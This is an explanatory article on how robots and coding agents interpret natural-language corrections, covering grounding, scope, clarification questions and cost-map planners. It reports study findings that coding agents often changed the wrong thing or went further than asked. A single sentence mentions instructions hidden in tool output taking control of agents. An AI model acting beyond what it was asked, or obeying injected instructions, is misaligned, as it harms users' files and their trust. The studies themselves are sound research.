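# Natural-language corrections for embodied and software agents

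## What a natural-language correction is

A natural-language correction is a spoken or written sentence meant to change what an agent is doing, has done or will do. An agent here is any machine or program that acts by itself for a while, such as a robot arm that lays a table, a robot vacuum cleaner or a program that edits code. People correct agents for much the same reasons they correct each other. The first instruction was incomplete or misstated, and nobody noticed until the work had begun. Roboticists were publishing on the subject by 2017. Language models have since gained the ability to run commands and send email, and people now correct them too, mostly by typing.

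Take two cases. A person watches a robot arm carry a cup across a table and says "move further left". Another person watches a coding agent tidy a project folder and types "don't delete that file". A human helper would manage either without effort. For a machine, each sentence breaks down into five jobs:

1. Notice the sentence. The arm is already moving, so some part of the system has to listen while another part drives the motors. The coding agent reads everything as text, the user's messages along with file contents and error output, and has to pick out the line that is a correction from its user.
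2. Interpret it. "Further left" could mean a finger's width or half the table, and the speaker's left may be the robot's right. "Don't delete" leaves open whether the agent may rename the file, or empty it.
3. Ground it, which means tying the words to the objects, places, files or actions they refer to. "That file" is no use until it becomes one particular path on the disk.
4. Change something: a goal, a path, a list of steps.
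5. Keep the change for as long as the person wanted it.

An agent misgrounds words when it understands them but connects them to the wrong thing. For example, it might keep the wrong one of two configuration files with almost the same name and delete the other. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, describes grounding errors that go unnoticed through several sound-looking steps and become apparent only when the robot later touches something.

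The fourth job has a snag of its own, which is that the agent may already have acted. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues built a system for people who misspeak and then correct their own instructions to a robot. Once it has detected a correction, it has to settle whether the robot can abort the action in progress or must first undo steps it has finished. (A deleted file may allow neither.)

The fifth job depends on scope, meaning the cases and the period to which the speaker wants the correction to apply. Speakers seldom state it. "Move further left" probably expires once the cup is down, while "don't delete that file" should hold at least until the clean-up ends. In the block-building task in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020), a teacher objects to a single move by stating a general rule, "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks",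 which the agent also has to obey in towers it has not built yet. A correction that applies this broadly becomes a constraint, a standing limit on what the agent may do, such as "ask before deleting".

### Other ways to steer a machine

Unlike a first instruction, which can be understood on its own, a correction depends on something the agent has done or is about to do. For example, "further left" is meaningless without a position to compare against. The distinction isn't strict, though. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) presents a correction system for a robot arm that also follows ordinary instructions when the arm has no task yet.

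A score rates one attempt with a number, and a ranking picks the better of two, whereas a sentence can also name the change the person wants. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* compares scoring to dog training, because the trainer rewards or punishes the robot while it carries out a command. Scoring is appealing because the trainer doesn't need to be able to do the task, whereas a demonstrator must perform it, often through a clumsy remote-control rig.

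A person can also correct a robot by pushing it. In 2025, MIT News described a method that lets a person nudge a robot towards the right bowl as soon as it reaches for the wrong one. For a small adjustment within arm's length, this may well work better than talking. Sharma and colleagues point out that joysticks and hand guidance give fine control but take skill and undivided attention, and that a robot has to guess the intention behind a few shoves if it is to reuse the lesson elsewhere. A sentence conveys the intention more directly but introduces ambiguity. For a coding agent, which has no body to push, the nearest equivalent is to open the file and make the edit oneself.

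A critique is a correction that comments on finished or partial work and leaves the repair to the agent. For example, "This function breaks on empty input" is a critique, but "Add a check for empty input" is not, because it states the repair.

### States, actions, costs and rewards

A toy version of the cup example can introduce the few terms that most of the technical work uses. The table is divided into columns, numbered from left to right. The cup starts at column 9, and the robot, told to put it "near the plate", has chosen column 5.

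The state is the situation at one moment, here the column where the cup is. The actions are the available moves, here one column left or right. A policy is the rule or network that chooses the next action from what the agent observes, such as "go left until column 5". A cost function assigns a number to every state or action, and a planner chooses the path with the lowest total cost. If the cost is the distance to the goal, column 9 has a cost of 4, column 6 has a cost of 1 and column 5 has a cost of 0. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so a learner tries to make the reward as large as it can.

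Now suppose the person wanted the cup in column 3. The robot's cost function is lowest where the cup is now, in column 5, but the person's is lowest two columns to the left. Sharma and colleagues describe corrections as a way to narrow this gap between the cost in the person's mind and the cost in the robot's planner. "Move further left" is evidence that the person's lowest cost lies to the left of column 5, but it doesn't specify which column.

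An agent can also fail when its goal is correct. If a tall vase stands between the cup and column 3, a planner that always moves to reduce the remaining distance may stop at the vase, because every way around it increases the distance at first. The person should then supply a route and leave the goal unchanged. The wording of this correction might be nearly identical to that of one that changes the goal.

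The same terms fit the coding agent, though less neatly. Its state is the disk plus the conversation so far, its actions are commands, and its policy is a language model. If tests supply the reward, deleting a file of notes doesn't lower it, because the tests pass either way, so the user's correction has to supply what the reward leaves out.

The two kinds of agent that matter most today are vision-language-action models (VLAs) and software agents. A VLA is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It has no explicit cost function to edit, so a correction has to be made through the instruction, further training, or an extra mechanism around the network. A software agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what text the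 model receives. That text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount the model can read at one time. When the window fills up, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary that may not mention a file named in an earlier correction.

### Where a correction can act

The fourth job, changing something, allows a good deal of choice. A system's designers can route a correction to any of six places.

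| Place | "Move further left" | "Don't delete that file" |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The goal moves to a column further left | Losing the file now counts as failing the task |
| Movement | The arm bends its path while travelling | No close counterpart; the harness can stop a command before it finishes |
| Plan | The arm sets the cup down on the left before it fetches the plate | The agent drops one step of the clean-up and keeps the rest |
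| Draft | The robot revises a proposed table layout | The agent rewrites a clean-up script that it has not run |
| Memory | A stored note that this person likes cups on the left | A stored note that this file must stay |
| Weights | A training example for later versions of the policy | A training example for later versions of the model |

Sharma and colleagues use corrections to change a robot's objective. In their opening example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner narrows the goal ("Clean only the living room"), adds a constraint ("Don't go into the bathrooms!") or guides the robot around a wall when it gets stuck. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, use corrections to change the robot's movement. As an arm slides a book into a shelf, the user can say "tilt down a little bit" and the arm adjusts immediately. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving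 Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, describe a system with a memory, which stores what it extracts from a correction and retrieves it when a similar situation comes up. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* presents a robot that everyday users can keep teaching after they take it home, by telling it what it did wrong.

Where a correction is applied largely determines how long its effect lasts. A change to a robot arm's path lasts a second, while a change to the model's weights affects every later user. Neither extreme suits "don't delete that file". If the effect is momentary, the agent may delete the file ten minutes later, and careless training could produce a model that refuses to delete anything.

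### From assistive arms to a field of its own

Roboticists had worked out how to ground instructions before anyone studied corrections as a separate topic. For example, *A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators* uses a probabilistic model, the Distributed Correspondence Graph, to infer the most likely set of planning constraints from a sentence (regions the robot should reach, states it should avoid). A separate planner then searches for a motion that satisfies them, so the model doesn't have to search through every possible action.

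*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) studies sentences that correct an assistive arm while it carries out an earlier instruction. Later work on using language to change a robot's path, such as *ExTraCT* (2024), cites it.

In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) fed corrections directly into the policy, without a planner. An ordinary instruction-following policy is π(a | s, L), the probability of taking action a in state s given the instruction L. Their agent tries the task once, producing a trajectory τ, the record of every state and action. It then receives a correction c that depends on what happened, and the next attempt uses π(a | s, L, τ, c). Each further attempt adds another pair of trajectory and correction. One module of the network encodes the instruction,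 a second encodes each past attempt with its correction and averages the results, and a third combines all this with the current state to choose an action. The weights stay fixed while the agent takes corrections, so it adapts only through the network's inputs, as a present-day language model does with a correction in its context window.

The network has to learn beforehand what corrections mean. For each training task, Co-Reyes and colleagues used an expert policy trained on the true reward. The network made an attempt, received a correction and tried again, up to a fixed number of corrections, while the expert labelled every state the network visited with the best action. Once it had gone through all the tasks, the network trained on the pooled labels, and then the next round of attempts began. Because the data came from its own attempts, the network trained on mistakes it had actually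 made.

Two simulations tested the method. In the first, an agent had to find an object somewhere in six rooms with closed doors and carry it to a coloured square in another room. Without corrections, it completed about 7 per cent of the subgoals in unfamiliar tasks. This rose to 46 per cent with one correction, 73 per cent with three and 82 per cent with five. A version given all five subgoals at the start completed 73 per cent. In the second simulation, a gripper had to push a block to a spot that the instruction described only as close to another block. Five corrections such as "Move a little left" increased the share of the distance covered from 65 to 90 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for a system given the exact coordinates.

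These are good results for corrections that a program wrote from a fixed grammar. In the rooms task, the program always named the first subgoal that the agent had missed, so each correction gave the agent a fact hidden behind a door and also showed how far it had got. The full list of subgoals did not show this progress. Co-Reyes and colleagues conclude that their method did better with less information, but that is true only if the progress marker doesn't count as information. Vaguer corrections helped much less. The agent scored 56 per cent after five hints like "goal room is southwest" and 9 per cent after five like "you are in the wrong room".

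In another of their tests, the agent saw only the latest correction instead of all of them, and its score after five corrections was 63 per cent rather than 82. It tended to forget what it had already done and undo its own progress.

Later work was larger in scale and used human wording. Google Research's *Talking to Robots in Real Time* presents Interactive Language, a policy trained by imitation that follows open-ended spoken commands as they come, many of them small corrections. According to The Decoder, the researchers reported a success rate of about 93.5 per cent over more than 87,000 different phrases.

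By September 2026 the subject had spread far beyond robots. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, use that name for any method in which an agent receives feedback in natural language and improves its behaviour with it, whether the feedback comes from a person, a tool, another model or the agent itself. They report that papers with terms such as "self-refine" and "verbal feedback" grew from a handful in early 2020 to several hundred. (A count of keywords partly measures fashion in vocabulary, but the growth is hard to miss in coding, medicine and mathematics alike.)

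Their survey sorts the field by when the language takes effect. Language can define the task before the agent starts, redirect a single run, or change the weights in training. When a coding agent fixes a reported bug, the bug report defines the task, error messages redirect each new attempt, and the saved attempts later become training data. The same words can therefore have different effects. "Don't delete that file" is part of the goal when it appears in the task description, but it redirects the run if the user types it halfway through.

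Corrections don't fit neatly into the scheme, because a correction often redefines the task while the agent is performing it. Tayal and colleagues group Sharma and colleagues' corrections with methods that define a task before any policy runs, although the user of that system can give a correction at any time. They acknowledge that several methods belong in more than one group.

Much of what they cover involves no human speaker, such as models that criticise their own answers or debate each other, and programs that return error messages. An agent built to act on verbal feedback will also act on bad feedback, and the survey cites experiments in which instructions hidden in a tool's output covertly took control of agents. A coding agent reads such output in the same context window as its user's corrections, such as "don't delete that file".

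## Working out what an ambiguous correction means

"Move further left" doesn't specify which way left is, how far to go, what should move or how long the request holds. Direction depends on a frame of reference, the viewpoint that defines words like "left" and "front". *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) uses three kinds identified by the linguist Stephen Levinson. An absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north. An intrinsic frame uses an object's own sides, so a car's left is the driver's left wherever the speaker stands. A relative frame uses a viewer's position. "Further left" is usually relative, but the viewer could be the speaker, the robot, or a camera if the speaker is watching from another room.

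In an example from *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), "the block on the left of this car" refers to one yellow block from the robot's side and a different one from the person's. The meaning of such phrases also varies by language. When English speakers describe a ball beside a tree, they reverse their own front and back but not their left and right, so "in front of the tree" means the near side and "left of the tree" means the speaker's left. Tamil speakers reverse left and right as well. Hausa speakers reverse neither, so the front of the tree is its far side.

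*AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) tries to teach these distinctions to vision-language models, which take in images and text, using a dataset that labels the frame of reference in each description. The paper reports better spatial reasoning than existing models but describes the problem as largely unsolved for everyday language.

The other gaps have less to do with geometry. "Move" has no object, so it could refer to the cup, the empty gripper or the plate. If there are two identical cups on the table, even "move the cup" may confuse a system that maps costs onto the scene. The best evidence of how long the request holds is often the reason given for it. "Further left, I'm left-handed" sounds permanent, whereas "further left, the soup's coming" does not.

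In the correction "Don't delete that file", both the object and the verb are ambiguous. "That file" might be the one the agent has just named, the one open in the user's editor or the next one on the deletion list. The verb is harder to interpret, because what the ban covers depends on why the user cares about the file. If they want the contents, the agent can move the file but shouldn't overwrite it. If another program reads the file from its current location, the agent shouldn't move it, though adding a line may be harmless. If the file is evidence in a dispute, the agent shouldn't touch it at all.

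### Evaluation, command or description

An agent also has to decide what kind of remark it has received. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds. An evaluation, such as "Good job", comments on what the agent just did. A command, such as "You should have gone to the living room", names what it should have done. A description, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", states a preference that applies beyond that attempt.

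In this model, every action has features (for example, "near the laptop"), each feature has a weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights that apply. The learner has to estimate the weights. It reduces each sentence to a sentiment score ζ, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list f of the features the sentence is about. It models ζ as f · w, the combined weight of those features, plus noise, and adjusts its estimate of the weights w to fit. The three readings differ only in f, which lists the features of the whole attempt for an evaluation, the features of the actions referred to for a command, and the features mentioned for a description.

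Suppose a robot has put a cup on the right side of a desk, next to a laptop, and the user says "Not by the laptop". The only other spot next to the laptop is on the left side. The table applies the update rule of Sumers and colleagues with their starting settings. The sentiment is −10, the score their system gave to "Not a good move", and all weights start at 0.

| Reading | What the sentence is about | Near the laptop | Right side | Left side |
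|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The placement just made | −9.6 | −9.6 | 0 |
| Command | Both placements next to the laptop | −12.7 | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| Description | The laptop | −9.8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the evaluation reading, the robot also learns to avoid the right side of the desk, which nobody objected to. Under the command reading, it penalises both sides equally. The penalties cancel when it compares left with right, but they would matter if a spot in the middle became free. Only the description reading limits what the robot learns to the laptop.

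Sumers and colleagues paired 208 people in a game to study how people teach. In each round, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes of unknown value. The other player could see the values and sent chat messages after the round. Evaluations appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptions in 34 per cent and commands in 6 per cent. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to evaluations as their partners improved. Commands were probably rare because listing the best shapes to collect takes longer than saying which colour is good, so the proportions might be very different for a robot arm in motion.

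The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with three artificial learners. The "literal" learner, which used only the sentiment in the words, earned 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score, and a small neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0 per cent. The "pragmatic" learner earned 42.8 per cent, close to the 44.3 per cent that human learners earned with the advantage of seeing their score.

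The pragmatic learner added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a bare mention as praise, so "pink circles" meant that pink circles are good, and it lowered the value of anything the teacher left out. These assumptions suited the game, but the second could be badly wrong when an agent is deleting files. It suggests that a user who says "don't delete that file" doesn't mind losing the others. That may be right if the user has read the whole deletion list and objected to one item, but not if they have seen only the first line.

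### Weighing two possible goals

Bayesian interpretation makes such assumptions explicit. The agent lists the goals the speaker might have and gives each a prior, its probability before the speaker says anything. For each goal, it then estimates the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would choose that sentence. Finally, it multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the sentence.

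In the earlier cup example, the robot has put the cup down in column 5 of the table, and the person says "move further left". The robot considers two goals, column 4 and column 3, and expects small corrections to be more common. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of "move further left" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
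| Column 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The likelihood for column 4 is low because a person who wanted a single step would probably have said "a little". The absence of those words is enough evidence to make column 3 the most probable.

The robot can get more evidence by moving to column 4 and waiting. Suppose a satisfied person would say "further left" again 5 per cent of the time, while someone who wanted column 3 would do so 80 per cent of the time. If the person repeats the correction, the posterior probability of column 3 rises to about 95 per cent.

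This result depends on the likelihoods matching how the speaker talks. If this person never adds "a little", both likelihoods should be 0.6, so the sentence favours neither goal and column 4 is again the more likely, at 70 per cent. The method also assumes that the speaker knows what they want, has seen where the cup is and hasn't misspoken.

The worst case is when the robot's list of possible goals omits the one the person means. If the person is sitting opposite the robot and means their own left, the cup should go to column 6. But the robot divides all its probability between columns 4 and 3, so each time the person repeats "further left", it becomes more confident as it moves the cup the wrong way.

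### Guess or ask

With a posterior of 56 per cent, a guess will be wrong 44 per cent of the time. Whether the agent should ask first depends on how long a mistake takes to fix and how long a question takes. If putting a cup right and asking a question each take three seconds, the robot should guess, since guessing loses only 1.3 seconds on average. If restoring a deleted file takes two hours, even a 1 per cent chance of error loses 72 seconds on average, which justifies a ten-second question.

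An agent can only make this comparison if its probabilities are trustworthy, and a language model's confidence often isn't. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed an early remedy, KnowNo. In their example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

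1. A language model writes up to four candidate actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system reads off the probability of each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

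The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. The researchers collected 400 such cases and recorded how much probability the model gave to the right option in each. For a target of 85 per cent success, they set the threshold so that the right option's probability exceeds it in roughly 85 per cent of cases (slightly more, to allow for chance in the sample). The target will hold even if the model is badly overconfident, provided that new situations resemble the old ones.

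In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and the arm succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent for a version that never asked for help. It needed help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. With a simpler rule, which adds the most probable options until their combined probability reaches a set level, the arm needed help at 72 per cent of steps and succeeded about as often.

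The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly, the text given to the model lists the right objects and the arm can do what the model chooses. It also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot that always asked would meet the target. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still met its target, but by asking for help in 86 per cent of cases.

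### Noticing that something is missing

Software agents usually work without such a threshold, so the model determines whether they ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing most of the code snippets and error messages. An agent then worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

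When the instructions required models to ask questions, the answers helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its performance with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. The largest gain over working from the short version alone was 74 per cent.

However, the agents rarely asked unless told to. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either a full or a shortened report and let it decide whether to ask questions. They told the model either that it could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that questions were critical to success (the strong prompt). The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a shortened report (missed) and how often it asked about a full one (needless).

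| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures under the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, Qwen never asked, and DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. The test counted only questions in the first three turns. The missing details were also obvious, and subtler gaps may be harder to spot. The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one.

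These models are now old, but newer evidence points the same way. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests coding agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and other recent models, reports that methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, analysed almost 18,000 real coding sessions and found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Users made up for it by interrupting in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushing back in another 45.7 per cent. (These users had volunteered to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.)

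Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what happens when an agent doesn't ask for clarification. They took 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code project, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, changing only the wording. A version could be vague about the action, vague about the target ("the old one", where several things are old), or indicate that a mistake would affect a shared live system.

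Agents changed the wrong thing, went further than necessary or did both in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets were the biggest cause of agents acting on the wrong thing. Agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious, although asking a question is most useful then. The researchers had switched off the usual requests for confirmation, which favours action, but the agents could still reply with a question.

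### The cost of too many questions

An agent could avoid most of these errors by asking about everything, but people stop reading questions that are nearly always pointless. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Some of those approvals must be careful, but a person who has already approved forty requests will probably also approve one to delete the wrong file.

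Extra questions can also make the work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examines 700 underspecified programming tasks, reports that extra questions waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant or unusable answers, which offsets what the agent learns. Some questions are also impossible for the user to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task and Sonnet 4 roughly four, but the two obtained similar amounts of information.

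A high rate of asking does not by itself show that an agent asks at the right times. *CLEAT* (2026) presents an agent trained to decide when to ask. It questions 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and decides correctly whether to ask for 83.95 per cent of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods asked at a similar rate but made the right decision considerably less often. *CONTRA* selects questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. It seems right to select questions about corrections the same way. If an agent was going to keep both the draft and the backup, it doesn't need to ask which one "that file" means.

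### Testing a reading before relying on it

An agent can also try an interpretation and see whether the person objects, as the robot did when it paused at column 4. Li, Jiang and Li (2026) turn this into a general method, TRACE, in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*. They treat what the user wants as a set of hidden constraints and each piece of feedback as a clue to one of them.

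A misreading that the system adopts as a rule does more harm than a single bad suggestion. Suppose someone wants a comedy from the 1990s, but the system misreads a remark and considers only films from the 1980s from then on. It then can't suggest any film the user would accept, even if it learns that they want a comedy.

TRACE treats a constraint it extracts from feedback as a proposal. It adds the proposal to the constraints it has already accepted, recommends films that satisfy all of them and checks whether the user's reply contradicts the proposal. If the proposal is "1980s" and the user replies "I wanted something from the 90s", TRACE drops it. If the user replies "I wanted a comedy", TRACE keeps the proposal, since the reply only reveals another constraint to try later. A proposal becomes permanent if no reply contradicts it for a fixed number of rounds.

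Repeated corrections matter because a user won't mention every fault each time. If the user's feedback contradicts a wrong constraint with probability q in each round, the constraint survives m rounds with probability (1 − q)^m. When q is 0.3, it survives five rounds about 17 per cent of the time and fifteen rounds about 0.5 per cent.

The main test used a film and television recommender with 100 simulated users. TRACE ended with an acceptable list for 73 per cent of users when limited to 20 recommendation lists each, and for 86 per cent when limited to 60. The best prompting methods, in which a small language model read the same feedback and tried again, reached 42 and 48 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely even, since TRACE picked titles by rule and didn't call a language model.

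TRACE is better compared with systems that extracted constraints in the same way but adopted them immediately. TRACE, with fifteen rounds per test, succeeded for 90 per cent of users, while the best of these other systems succeeded for 23 per cent. When the researchers deliberately corrupted half of the extracted constraints, success fell to 60 per cent for TRACE and 8 per cent for the other system.

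These tests require a lot of work from the user. In one published run, the simulated user wanted sports programmes from the 1980s, and the first reply revealed all three constraints (television, sport, the 80s). TRACE then showed 45 more lists to confirm them. Shortening the tests lowers the success rate surprisingly little. With one round per test and a cap of 20 lists, TRACE succeeded for 65 per cent of users after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback, compared with 73 per cent after 18.6 rounds in the longer tests.

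The simulated users also spoke in fixed templates, which simple rules could decode. When Li and colleagues had a small language model judge whether a reply contradicted a constraint, the success rate of a version of TRACE that doesn't extract constraints fell from 51 to 12 per cent. A larger model might do better, but real users will be vaguer than the templates. The method's guarantees also assume that the true constraints are on its list of candidates and that the user doesn't change their mind.

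Testing an interpretation by acting on it also requires that a wrong guess do no harm. A bad film recommendation wastes a few seconds, but an agent can't safely delete a file to find out whether it's the one the user meant by "that file". It can instead list the files it intends to delete and let the user object before it runs the command.

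## Adding a correction to a motion planner's costs

A motion planner adds up the costs along each possible path and chooses the one with the lowest total. Sharma and colleagues used a planner that simulates 500 possible movements over the next 30 time steps, moves the robot a short distance, and then plans again.

Before anyone speaks, the cost of a position is the sum of two terms:

C_R = C_T + C_B

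The task cost, C_T, is the straight-line distance to the goal. The base cost, C_B, penalises things the robot should never do, such as hitting an obstacle or bending a joint past its limit. A correction adds a third term, the language cost:

C_R* = C_T + C_B + C_L

The planner treats the new cost term like any other, so it still avoids collisions while following the correction. The earlier system by Broad and colleagues also fed corrections to a planner, but engineers had to write the list of possible constraints by hand. Sharma and colleagues trained a network to produce the costs directly.

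### From a sentence to a map

The language cost C_L is a map with a number for every position on the table. Two neural networks with the same structure produce it. Each takes in the sentence, an overhead picture of the table and the gripper's position. One outputs a cost map C, and the other outputs a mask M of ones and zeros. The system multiplies the two position by position, so C_L = C × M.

The mask separates goals from constraints. For "go to the left of the bottle", it has ones along a path from the gripper to that spot and zeros elsewhere. For "stay away from the bottle", it has ones everywhere, because the bottle matters wherever the robot is. (Taken literally, multiplying by zero would make every position off the path free, and the planner would head straight there. Sharma and colleagues describe the mask as marking the valid area, so the planner presumably treats the rest as closed.)

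Sharma and colleagues trained the networks on 100 simulated table layouts, each with two of four household items (a cracker box, a bleach bottle, a tin of Spam and a mustard bottle). The planner found paths from ten starting points in each layout, and the researchers used templates to generate the matching sentences. The target cost at each point on a path was the remaining distance along that path.

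This helps when a path has to bend, as it does around the vase in the earlier cup example. The straight-line distance rises on the way around, but the distance along the path keeps falling.

For "stay away", the target cost was highest at the centre of the object and fell with distance. The cost network also outputs a map for speed, which handles sentences such as "go slower".

### One rule for constraints, another for goals

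The system repeats the same routine at every time step:

1. If the user has said something, both networks run.
2. If the mask contains only ones, the sentence is a constraint. The system adds its cost map to a list and keeps it there for the rest of the task.
3. If the mask contains zeros, the sentence is an intermediate goal. The system switches off the task cost and follows the language cost. The base cost and all earlier constraints still apply.
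4. When the language cost at the robot's position falls below a threshold, the robot has reached the intermediate goal. The system drops the language cost and switches the task cost back on.
5. The planner chooses the next action using whichever costs are active.

The paper's pseudocode leaves the task cost in the sum during step 3, although according to the text that cost should be switched off. With both costs active, the task cost pulls the arm towards the goal behind the vase while the correction cost pulls it round the side, and the arm may stop where the two balance.

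The routine keeps every constraint until the task ends and drops each intermediate goal once it is reached. It has no step for removing a constraint earlier, so "Stay away from the bottle" remains in force even if the user meant it to apply only until someone put the cap back on.

A user can also combine corrections, such as asking the robot to slow down, keep away from one object and go to the left of another, and the planner adds up all the maps. Users can also give intermediate goals in sequence to guide the arm around a crowded table one object at a time. Sharma and colleagues demonstrate such combinations but don't report a success rate for them.

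### How much a correction should weigh

When a planner adds a correction to its other costs, those costs can outweigh it. Suppose an arm has to carry a cup five squares to a plate, and a bottle stands beside the middle square of the route. The planner looks seven moves ahead. After each move, it adds one point to the cost for every square between the cup and the plate.

Going straight there costs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points. The detour, which sidesteps after one square and rejoins the route at the plate, costs 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 19. Moving one square and then waiting costs 7 × 4 = 28.

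Now the user says "stay away from the bottle". The correction's map adds 4 points for the square beside the bottle, 2 for each square diagonal to it and 1 for a square two away in a straight line. That makes 8 extra points for the straight route, 1 for the detour and none for waiting. The table multiplies these extra points by different weights. (The numbers are invented.)

| Weight of the correction | Straight past the bottle | Detour | One square, then wait | Robot's choice |
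|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19 | 28 | Straight |
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 28 | Straight |
| 2 | 26 | 21 | 28 | Detour |
| 10 | 90 | 29 | 28 | Wait |

With a weight of 1, the correction changes the costs but not the movement, so the user will probably think the robot didn't hear. With a weight of 2, the ranking changes and the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 10, even the detour passes too close to the bottle, so the robot waits and never delivers the cup. If the robot planned eight moves ahead, waiting would cost 32 and it would take the detour again, so the right weight depends on the planner's settings as well as on what the user wants.

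Sharma and colleagues scaled all the costs in their training data to between 0 and 255, so "stay away" presumably has about the same effect for a wine glass as for a tin of food.

In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) let a language model set the weights on a motion planner's costs. Their simulated car adds up several costs, including those for leaving its lane, missing its target speed, steering sharply and risking a collision. When a passenger says "I'm feeling dizzy", GPT-4o-mini puts more weight on smooth acceleration and steering. It then describes the change in everyday words, and the car applies it only if the passenger agrees.

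In one of their tests, the weight on collision risk was too small. The model received a description of a car that had already merged into a clear lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. The researchers applied the resulting weights from the start of the manoeuvre, and the car hit another vehicle before merging. By the paper's formula, the weight on collision risk was 100, compared with 150 for a more cautious description that caused no crash. The weight on speed was about two and a half times as high as it was for the cautious description. The researchers had chosen 100 by hand as a safe default, so a weight that works in one situation can fail in another. The cost function also had a large fixed penalty for paths above a certain risk, but this didn't prevent the crash.

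A system doesn't have to choose a weight for a correction that bans something outright. In *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an operator's sentences into entries on a delivery robot's cost map. A closed zone gets a cost of 254, the same as a solid obstacle, so the planner won't cross it to save time. A zone that the robot may cross but should preferably avoid gets a cost between 0 and 252. A timer or an event such as a fire alarm can lift a ban.

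Where entries overlap, the map keeps the highest value instead of adding them up. Two mild objections to the same aisle, at 120 each, give it a value of 120, so mild objections can't add up to a ban. The drawback is that the second objection has no effect.

The ban affects only the overall route. The controller that handles the robot's local movements doesn't receive it, so the robot could stray into a closed zone while avoiding an obstacle. Translation errors may be a bigger risk. Four small language models each translated between 107 and 142 of 150 commands correctly, and the system accepted between 3 and 20 wrong translations from each. In a few of these, the model had dropped a ban the operator had requested. The system's automatic checks can't detect such an omission, because the remaining instructions are still valid.

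Commands that contained a correction or a distracting remark were among the hardest. The weakest model converted 53 per cent of them correctly, compared with 83 per cent of plainly worded commands.

### How well it worked on a robot arm

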